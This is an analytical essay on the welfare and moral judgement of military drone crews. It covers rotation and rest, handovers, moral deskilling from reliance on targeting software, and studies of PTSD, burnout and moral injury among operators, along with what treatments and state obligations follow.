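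After a deployment, most military units return home to rest and train, a period the Pentagon calls dwell. Reaper crews fight from their home base, so for years they had no dwell. In January 2017, the Air Force approved a policy of alternating combat and dwell, which it planned to apply fully by 2024. Monroe and Daniel's *Changing the MQ-9 Employment Paradigm* describes how selected crews began alternating in October 2020, after squadrons had spent two decades in nearly continuous combat.

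In *Flipping the Script*, Schmitt, a Reaper pilot, describes a programme that rotated four squadrons so that three could fight while one had dwell, or time out of combat. The first squadron got 60 days. Schmitt calculates that the programme gave the squadrons about 0.3 months of dwell for each month of combat. The Pentagon's goal for ordinary deployments is three months of dwell for each month deployed. To meet that goal while keeping three squadrons in combat, the Air Force would need 12.

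Rest rules within a posting have also been hard to apply. The Air Force planned to change crews' shifts every four to six months, but GAO found squadrons changing them every five to eight weeks. Specialists at one base said three to four months would let the body adjust. Crews must report when they haven't had enough rest, but health officials said crews often don't. Members of one focus group explained that they didn't want to leave colleagues with the extra work. A commander who relies on self-reports will therefore miss many of the people who most need a break.

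Schmitt argues that leaders have given crews too little dwell (time away from combat missions) because they regard it as a welfare measure. Between flights, crews train, do paperwork and supervise staff, and surveys suggest that they find these extra duties more stressful than combat. Schmitt wants crews to have enough dwell to finish this work, so that they can concentrate on combat when they return to it. On this view, rest improves operational effectiveness, but it takes crews away from missions that commanders want flown now.

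### What a departing crew takes with it

Rotation can also make a strike more dangerous for civilians. Suppose a crew has watched a house for two weeks and knows that a van brings children home at four o'clock. If the replacement crew receives only the coordinates and the words "suspected command post", it may fire just after the children get home.

Even without rotation, some of this knowledge is split between crews. A crew on an eight-hour shift sees at most a third of each day, so the night crew may never see the van. A shared log of who comes and goes would help, as would an overlap in which the outgoing crew briefs the incoming one. With eight-hour shifts, three half-hour overlaps would add 1.5 crew-hours per station each day. Changing crews every two hours to keep them alert would raise that to 6. A commander could instead replace the pilot and the sensor operator at different times,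 so that one of them always knows the site.

But long familiarity can also entrench a mistake, as it may have done for the team that followed Zemari Ahmadi around Kabul. A newcomer might have wondered why a suspected bomber was making so many ordinary stops. For a newcomer to help, the handover has to separate what people saw from what they concluded. Reporting "he loaded containers into the car" rather than "he loaded explosives" leaves the newcomer room for doubt and avoids passing on the error.

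### Moral deskilling

Crews need practice as well as rest, and both have to fit into the same short break from combat. Schmitt reports that before the dwell programme, Reaper crews qualified for their missions and then didn't train again until they became instructors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force RPA Pilots Facing Intense Ops Tempo, Long Road to Dwell* reports that crews did most of their upgrade training while flying to real air strikes.

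Software may remove a different kind of practice, that of making moral decisions. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Vallor (2013) warns of moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through disuse. She starts from Aristotle's view that people become good at moral decisions by making them repeatedly and learning from the results. An officer who supervises automated weapons may have only a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or dozens of machines to watch, and so gets little of this practice. But the officer needs experience of similar decisions to overrule a machine wisely. Keeping a human veto therefore doesn't solve the problem, because eventually nobody may be qualified to use it.

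Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, extend the argument to decision-support systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They think that even accurate software can weaken officers' judgement if officers habitually defer to it. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, likewise argues that soldiers acquire many military virtues through repeated practice on the job and will lose them without it.

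The mechanism is plausible, but these authors argue from philosophy and do not measure anyone's judgement before and after using such a system. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* takes the worry seriously but questions whether deskilling is the right concept for autonomous weapons. Officers can only lose a skill they had, and experienced officers made terrible decisions about whom to attack long before AI. A young officer who has always used the software may instead never have learned to decide without it.

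### Practising without the machine

Ringquist and Thompson propose that staffs practise planning and intelligence work both with and without AI. This would also prepare them for a war in which the enemy cuts off the software. They do not report testing the idea, and no published trial appears to have measured whether such practice preserves moral judgement.

Vallor doubts that simulators can provide adequate moral practice, because they lack the detail and moral weight of real decisions. The woodlouse experiment somewhat supports this doubt, since students who knew the killing was simulated showed no sign of the initial reluctance. But a simulator could still teach officers to check the date of an image or ask who uses a building, even if it can't make them feel the seriousness of killing someone.

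Past strikes might be better practice cases than invented ones, because real people died or were spared. An officer could see the original evidence without the software's recommendation, decide whether to attack, and then learn what investigators found. Ten cases a week at four minutes each would take 40 minutes, plus time for discussion. To test whether the sessions work, a military could randomly assign officers to them or to their usual training. Six months later, both groups would judge new cases in which the software is wrong or switched off. Researchers would count the wrongful strikes the officers approved and the valid targets they missed, and ask how responsible they felt.

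Vallor would go further and restrict automation to tasks that people consistently do badly, leaving officers real decisions to learn from. A headquarters could try this with planned strikes on buildings, where a slower decision seldom loses the target. Officers deciding without the software might miss a school that it would have flagged, and civilians could be killed as a result. The software should therefore check each target after the officers have decided and before anyone fires.

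## Does moral engagement increase moral injury?

Practising hard decisions and learning their results may help operators protect civilians, but it also brings them closer to the people they kill. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) describes a drone pilot whose target was a notorious helper of terrorists. The pilot, who had children himself, waited for hours until the man had walked far enough away from his child. The missile killed the man but not the child, who then walked back to the body and tried to put the pieces together. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

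His patience saved the child, but the concern behind it probably made the aftermath harder to watch. Many countermeasures create this dilemma. They reduce an operator's distance from the victims or make it harder to believe that somebody else made the decision. The distance and the belief may both have been protecting the operator from distress.

Drone crews are the best group to study because they already see much of what a display of human consequences would show. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British Reaper crews, calls this the "re-humanising of targets". Tine Molendijk, who studies moral injury in soldiers, told Radboud University that small drones flown with video goggles are also intimate, because the operator follows a person up close and sees the impact. Findings about crews may not apply to officers who approve strikes from a list, because they see much less.

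### Three kinds of harm

Researchers have measured three conditions in drone crews, and a countermeasure could affect each of them differently.

| Condition | Typical signs | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Intrusive memories, avoidance, being constantly on guard | A symptom checklist or a clinical interview |
| Moral injury | Guilt, shame, loss of trust or meaning | The Moral Injury Events Scale |
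| Burnout | Exhaustion, cynicism about the work | A questionnaire about work |

PTSD is a psychiatric diagnosis and moral injury is not, though *Moral Injury and Post‐Traumatic Stress Disorder in War* notes that the American diagnostic manual has a code for a "Moral, Religious or Spiritual Problem". Since 2013 the manual has counted exposure to trauma through a screen toward a PTSD diagnosis, but only if the exposure happened at work. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, cites clinicians who find guilt and loss of trust in both conditions, but associate PTSD more with fear and moral injury more with sorrow and shame.

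One person can have both PTSD and moral injury. In *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues describe a former Reaper sensor operator they call Tom, who guided a missile into a house after weeks of surveillance. A wounded man ran out carrying a small child who wasn't moving. Tom later had nightmares and avoided children's birthday parties, both signs of PTSD, and he also blamed himself.

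The usual measures have flaws that matter here. The Moral Injury Events Scale has nine items about wrongs a person has seen or done, and about betrayal. It relies on the person's own moral standards, so an operator who has killed a family through carelessness and sees nothing wrong with it can get a healthy score. The current PTSD checklist, the PCL-5, includes questions about self-blame and strong feelings such as guilt, so some correlation between feeling responsible and having PTSD symptoms is built into the questionnaire.

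### How common is PTSD among drone crews?

The psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine have done much of the research. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3 per cent had symptoms at the level of PTSD. Norrholm and colleagues cite estimates of 4 to 18 per cent for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan.

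Clinical interviews give a lower figure. Wood, Chappelle and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, interviewed 85 operators and found nobody with current PTSD caused by remote warfare. If the true rate were 4.3 per cent, a random sample of 85 would contain no cases only about 2 per cent of the time:

0.957⁸⁵ ≈ 0.02

So the checklist may count people a clinician would not diagnose. But operators may hide symptoms from a military clinician because a diagnosis could affect their careers.

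Army medical records are consistent with the interviews. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. After adjusting for age, combat experience and other differences, operators were 34 per cent less likely than other soldiers to receive a PTSD diagnosis at any given time (95 per cent confidence interval, 20 to 46 per cent). They were also 35 per cent less likely to be screened for it, so doctors may have missed some cases. Among those who were screened, adjusted scores were similar for operators and other soldiers.

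These results count against the idea that remote killing usually leads to PTSD. They don't settle whether moral engagement increases moral injury, because the comparison group included infantry, most Army drones carry no missiles, and the records don't show who felt responsible for a death.

Burnout is more common. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson et al., 2017) cites surveys in which about 20 per cent of operators felt emotionally exhausted. Most operators blamed working conditions and family strain for their distress, and did not rate killing as a main cause. Killing could still be very harmful to some of them, since everyone on a squadron works shifts but few may have seen a strike kill a child.

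### Civilian deaths and feeling responsible

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, later surveyed 715 drone personnel who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time. About 44 of them (6.15 per cent) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher for people aged 31 to 40 and for those who worked 51 hours a week or more.

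The risk of PTSD symptoms also rose with the number of times people had watched enemy forces kill civilian bystanders, and with the number of times they had felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. Anticipating the danger to bystanders made no difference, so a casualty estimate before a strike may do little to reduce the distress afterwards.

The first of these findings suggests that crews can be distressed even by deaths they did not cause. They had not killed those bystanders, but they may have had to watch without being able to help.

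In interviews with 74 members of Predator and Reaper crews, those who had witnessed civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely as others to report negative reactions (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.11 to 3.26). The figure for those who had seen damage to property was almost the same, at 1.94. Perhaps any strike that went wrong upset crews, or perhaps the strikes that damaged property often killed civilians too.

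The interviewers also checked whether crews reacted worse when they knew the target well or had high-definition video, and found no clear link with either. This is mildly reassuring for designers who want to show operators more, but a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 74.

The most direct evidence on moral injury comes from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), which compared the events that about 370 drone personnel had experienced through their screens with their scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale. These events predicted moral injury about twice as strongly as support from colleagues and leaders did. Events involving noncombatants or a sense of responsibility mattered most, particularly for distress about things people had witnessed. Support, especially from leaders, mattered mainly for feelings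 of betrayal.

The team also tested whether support weakened the link between events and moral injury. It ran 128 analyses, of which about six would be significant by chance. Two to three times that many were significant, but the results were inconsistent, and support sometimes seemed to make things worse. The analyses also reused the same people and overlapping questions, so they provide less evidence than 128 separate tests would.

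All of these studies of responsibility are cross-sectional, meaning the researchers asked about past events and present symptoms at the same time. Someone who is already depressed may look back and feel more responsible for a death than they did on the day. Colon Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the people who suffered most may have left the Air Force before the survey. The 2019 survey also had only about 44 cases, so its estimates of any one risk are rough. The studies show that feeling responsible for civilian deaths and being unwell tend to occur together, but not that making operators feel more responsible would make them ill.

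### What other troops' experience adds

Research on veterans suggests that killing does harm beyond the general stress of combat. Hijazi and colleagues describe several studies of Americans who fought in Vietnam. Even after allowing for combat experience, veterans who had killed reported more PTSD symptoms, more violent behaviour and more trouble functioning. The odds of suicidal thoughts were twice as high among those who had killed more often as among those who had killed rarely or never, after adjustment for combat, PTSD and depression.

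*The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study* separates moral injury by its source. Between 10.8 and 25.5 per cent of American combat veterans reported an experience that might cause it, depending on the type. Veterans who thought they had done wrong themselves were more likely to have a current mental disorder and suicidal thoughts. Betrayal by leaders or comrades predicted suicide attempts after deployment. A countermeasure that made operators feel responsible but left them distrusting their commanders could therefore expose them to both risks.

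These veterans differ from weapon operators in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They were in physical danger, which may have added to their trauma but also gave them a reason for killing that an operator in Nevada doesn't have.

An operator can also react strongly to a strike without being injured by it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about 74 per cent of the drone pilots Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo interviewed had an emotional reaction to their first strike. The share with PTSD symptoms was far lower in all of the surveys, so most people who react apparently don't develop the disorder.

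### Does moral disengagement protect operators?

If caring about victims harms operators, they might be safer not caring. Bandura called switching off self-reproach "moral disengagement". Its methods include two that Norrholm and colleagues mention, telling oneself that a terrorist leader deserved to die and letting the blame spread across the analysts, commanders and crew. They also relay a suggestion by Wayne Phelps, who wrote a book on remote killing, that spreading responsibility might help protect crews. Named sign-off is intended to concentrate responsibility instead.

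Disengagement plausibly protects drone crews in the short term, since a crew that has to fly again tomorrow may need some distance from what it did today. But no published study appears to have measured disengagement in drone crews before their strikes and then followed their health for years, so this protection is still a guess.

Some accounts suggest that moral disengagement only delays distress. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes Michael Haas, a former senior airman, whose colleagues invented colourful names for their targets and later struggled with numbness and guilt. Tennies (2019) reports that some intelligence analysts had insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the military. Hijazi and colleagues likewise suggest that operators may comply in combat and feel guilty once they have time to think. The evidence is weak because the analysts may not have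 disengaged, and people who disengaged and never suffered have little reason to talk to a reporter.

Disengagement could also be harmful in itself. *Conceptualizing moral health for military moral injury care* describes a hypothetical veteran who committed a sexual assault, blames the victim and feels no distress. By most definitions, he has no moral injury. According to the paper, his moral functioning is still impaired, because he can't or won't recognise a wrong and respond to it. An air force that judged its countermeasures only by its crews' mental health would count an operator who did wrong and felt no distress as a success.

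Blair and House found a less extreme version in crews who had been at war too long. These crews stopped feeling much after a strike, and some could not remember everyone they had killed. Blair and House fear that this numbness spreads to operators' families and becomes hard to reverse, which is one reason they want crews rotated out of combat.

### Three rival explanations

The simplest view is that moral engagement increases moral injury because operators find it painful to know whom they have killed. Correlations between felt responsibility and distress fit this view, but they also fit the alternatives.

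A second possibility is that engagement lowers moral injury. An operator who checks whether a building is still a military site may avoid a strike that would have haunted them. Blair, a pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, found that crews suffered less from some strikes when they knew more about the target, provided they agreed with the reasons for killing him. By their account, crews are worst off when they see clearly that the target is human but don't know why he has to die.

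Their argument draws on long experience with crews who hunted Islamic State leaders, but it has two weaknesses. First, the comfort depends on the information being right. The team that followed Zemari Ahmadi around Kabul thought it was stopping a bomber, and that belief can't have been much comfort once he turned out to be an aid worker. Second, a commander who wants calm crews has a reason to describe every target as a monster, which would make them less likely to have doubts.

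The third explanation is that people suffer moral injury when they feel responsible for something they could not control. Longo cites work by Molendijk and others on two dangers. A constant flow of information can give operators an illusion of control, which leaves them feeling powerless when a sensor fails. They can also feel remorse even when nobody has broken a rule or blamed them. This explanation fits the distress of crews who watched the enemy kill bystanders and the guilt of crews who could not save soldiers under fire. It would mean that operators in a moral crumple zone face moral injury as well as blame.

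| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement raises injury | Of two crews with similar strikes, the one more aware of its victims suffers more | The more aware crew is no worse off, even years later |
| Engagement lowers injury | Engaged crews cause fewer wrongful deaths, and fewer of their members are injured | Wrongful deaths fall but injuries don't |
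| Responsibility without control causes injury | Feeling responsible does most harm to people who could not have stopped or delayed the strike | It does just as much harm to people who could |

More than one of these can be true, and the balance may depend on which strikes a measure makes more distressing. Suppose 2 strikes in 100 are wrongful, and that a crew member has a 20 per cent chance of moral injury after a wrongful strike and a 1 per cent chance after any other. (The numbers are invented.) The expected number of injuries per 100 strikes is:

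2 × 0.20 + 98 × 0.01 = 1.38

A countermeasure then halves the number of wrongful strikes but makes each strike half as likely again to cause injury:

1 × 0.30 + 99 × 0.015 ≈ 1.79

Injuries rise by about 30 per cent, although the crew has done less wrong, because justified strikes are so much more common. If the measure instead added distress only after wrongful strikes, the total would fall slightly:

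1 × 0.30 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.29

This is a reason to prefer measures that correct facts over measures that stir feelings before every strike. Asking when an image was taken can prevent a wrongful strike without making a justified one much harder to live with. Showing a portrait of a neighbour on every screen would probably add distress each time.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to assess crews before their first strike, record what each member saw and whether they could have refused, and keep assessing them after they left the service. The Air Force could also randomly assign some squadrons an intervention, such as moral feedback after strikes. Detecting a fall in PTSD-level symptoms from 6 to 3 per cent would take about 750 people in each group, which is more in total than either of Chappelle's surveys included, and it would take even more if squadrons differed widely.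 Comparing symptom scores instead of counting cases would take fewer people and reveal smaller changes.

### What helps after a strike?

A common response to a disturbing event is psychological debriefing, in which people describe what happened and how they felt, usually within days. In the best-known review, from 2002, Suzanna Rose, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues examined 15 randomised trials, mostly of civilians after accidents, assaults and similar events, and concluded that a single session with an individual did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress.

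One of those trials raised the possibility that debriefing causes harm. Bisson's team offered a debriefing session to some patients with burns, and 26 per cent of them had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9 per cent of patients who had no session. The debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, which may explain part of the gap.

Soldiers usually talk in groups of people who know one another, so Amy Adler and colleagues (2008) tested group debriefing on 952 American peacekeepers returning from Kosovo. They randomly assigned platoons to a debriefing, a stress-management class or neither. The soldiers liked the debriefing, but it did not speed up their recovery. Among those who had experienced the most stress, debriefing had slight benefits but was also associated with more alcohol problems.

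Another format, the "Battlemind" debriefing, did better. It spent less time on reliving events and more on adjusting to life at home. In a trial of 2,297 soldiers back from Iraq, which Adler's team reported in 2009, those with heavy combat experience had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression four months after this debriefing than after ordinary stress education. A British trial of related training with 2,443 personnel found no improvement in mental health but a small drop in binge drinking.

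None of these trials included drone crews or people who had just learned they had killed a civilian, and they measured general distress rather than moral injury. They still give commanders good reason not to present a post-strike review as therapy. Nobody should have to describe their feelings about a strike in front of a commander.

Preparing reviews can also harm the people who do it, and any programme of moral feedback would create more of this work. Norrholm and colleagues describe Jane, who investigated drone accidents by watching the footage over and over. She developed nightmares and guilt, but took years to seek treatment because she had never deployed and thought that people who "just watched videos" couldn't have PTSD. She improved after a few months of prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients gradually confront traumatic memories.

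Many drone squadrons keep support nearby. House worked inside the units she counselled, and she and Blair recommend a counsellor with a security clearance who can watch missions and discuss a strike freely. Crews often don't seek help because they think outsiders won't understand. Rinehart (2026), in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, discusses Human Performance Teams, which are meant to reduce operators' stress, and military chaplains. American chaplains can promise almost complete confidentiality, which matters to an operator who fears losing flying duties.

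The case for embedded support is sensible, but no published trial appears to have compared squadrons with and without it. Colon Rivera and colleagues recommend training leaders to support their crews and giving extra help to people who have been involved in events with noncombatants. Their survey results make that a good place to start, but the survey did not test the training.

Clinicians disagree about how to treat operators who develop moral injury. Norrholm and colleagues think that standard PTSD therapies such as prolonged exposure work. *Treatment for Moral Injury* argues that those therapies don't address appropriate guilt or self-forgiveness, and supports a programme called Impact of Killing, which addresses both. In a pilot trial with 33 veterans who had already been through trauma therapy, those who received the programme improved more than those on a waiting list. This result is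 encouraging, although a waiting list is a weak comparison because it doesn't show whether the programme works better than another treatment.

### May a state ask this of its operators?

Alexander, a US Navy officer, cites Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, who consider it an ethical imperative to use autonomous weapons in place of people, partly because this would reduce moral injury. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, accepts that there might be less suffering overall if nobody bore the moral burden of war, but he asks what sort of people we would be.

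Alexander doubts that machines would remove the burden at all. A company commander feels responsible for what Marines do out of sight, even though each acts independently, and Alexander expects people who send out autonomous weapons to feel much the same. If he is right, automation could take away an operator's control but leave the guilt, which is the most dangerous combination under the third explanation. His argument is theoretical, and few people have been in that position yet.

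There is a strong case for imposing some burden on operators. Armies already ask soldiers to accept physical danger to spare civilians, and it would be odd to exempt remote operators from all discomfort for the same purpose. In the invented example, the worse version of the countermeasure caused about 4 extra moral injuries per 1,000 strikes and prevented 10 wrongful strikes, each of which might have killed a family. Most people, including many operators, would accept that exchange.

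But the operators' own welfare matters too. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* describes them as potential victims of their own violence, even though they face no physical risk. The harm can last for decades and can end in suicide. A state that deliberately makes operators feel responsible contributes directly to that harm and can't dismiss it as a private weakness.

It also matters what kind of distress a measure causes. A state has no duty to prevent the regret we would expect of Williams's lorry driver, and perhaps no right to. But despair that stops the driver from living an ordinary life does nothing for the child he killed. A state can reasonably ask operators to face what they have done, as long as it supports them while they do.

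At a minimum, the military should tell recruits about the risk before they volunteer, and give operators the time, information and authority to refuse a strike they believe is wrong. It should let them step back after a bad strike without damaging their careers. It also has to keep caring for them after they leave, since symptoms may last for years or appear late.

Operators are also owed recognition. In one experiment that Hijazi and colleagues cite, people felt more distress about killing when others treated it as less acceptable. When the Pentagon introduced a medal for drone operators in 2013, other troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), and the Pentagon soon cancelled it. A bill from Senators Jacky Rosen and Kevin Cramer would officially identify drone crews who take part in combat,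 according to Dayton Daily News' *Remote pilots operating drones in warfare would be eligible for combat-related benefits*. The senators say that without this status, crew members who leave may struggle to get good mental health care quickly.

According to Task & Purpose, Congress has also ordered the Pentagon, in section 737 of the defence bill, to assess how common PTSD, depression, burnout and moral injury are among people who work directly or indirectly with drones. A version published by the House Rules Committee gave the Pentagon 12 months to report, and no results appear to be public yet. A count of cases will help to plan care, and it could also help to separate the three explanations if the researchers ask each person whether they felt responsible for a death and whether they could have prevented it.
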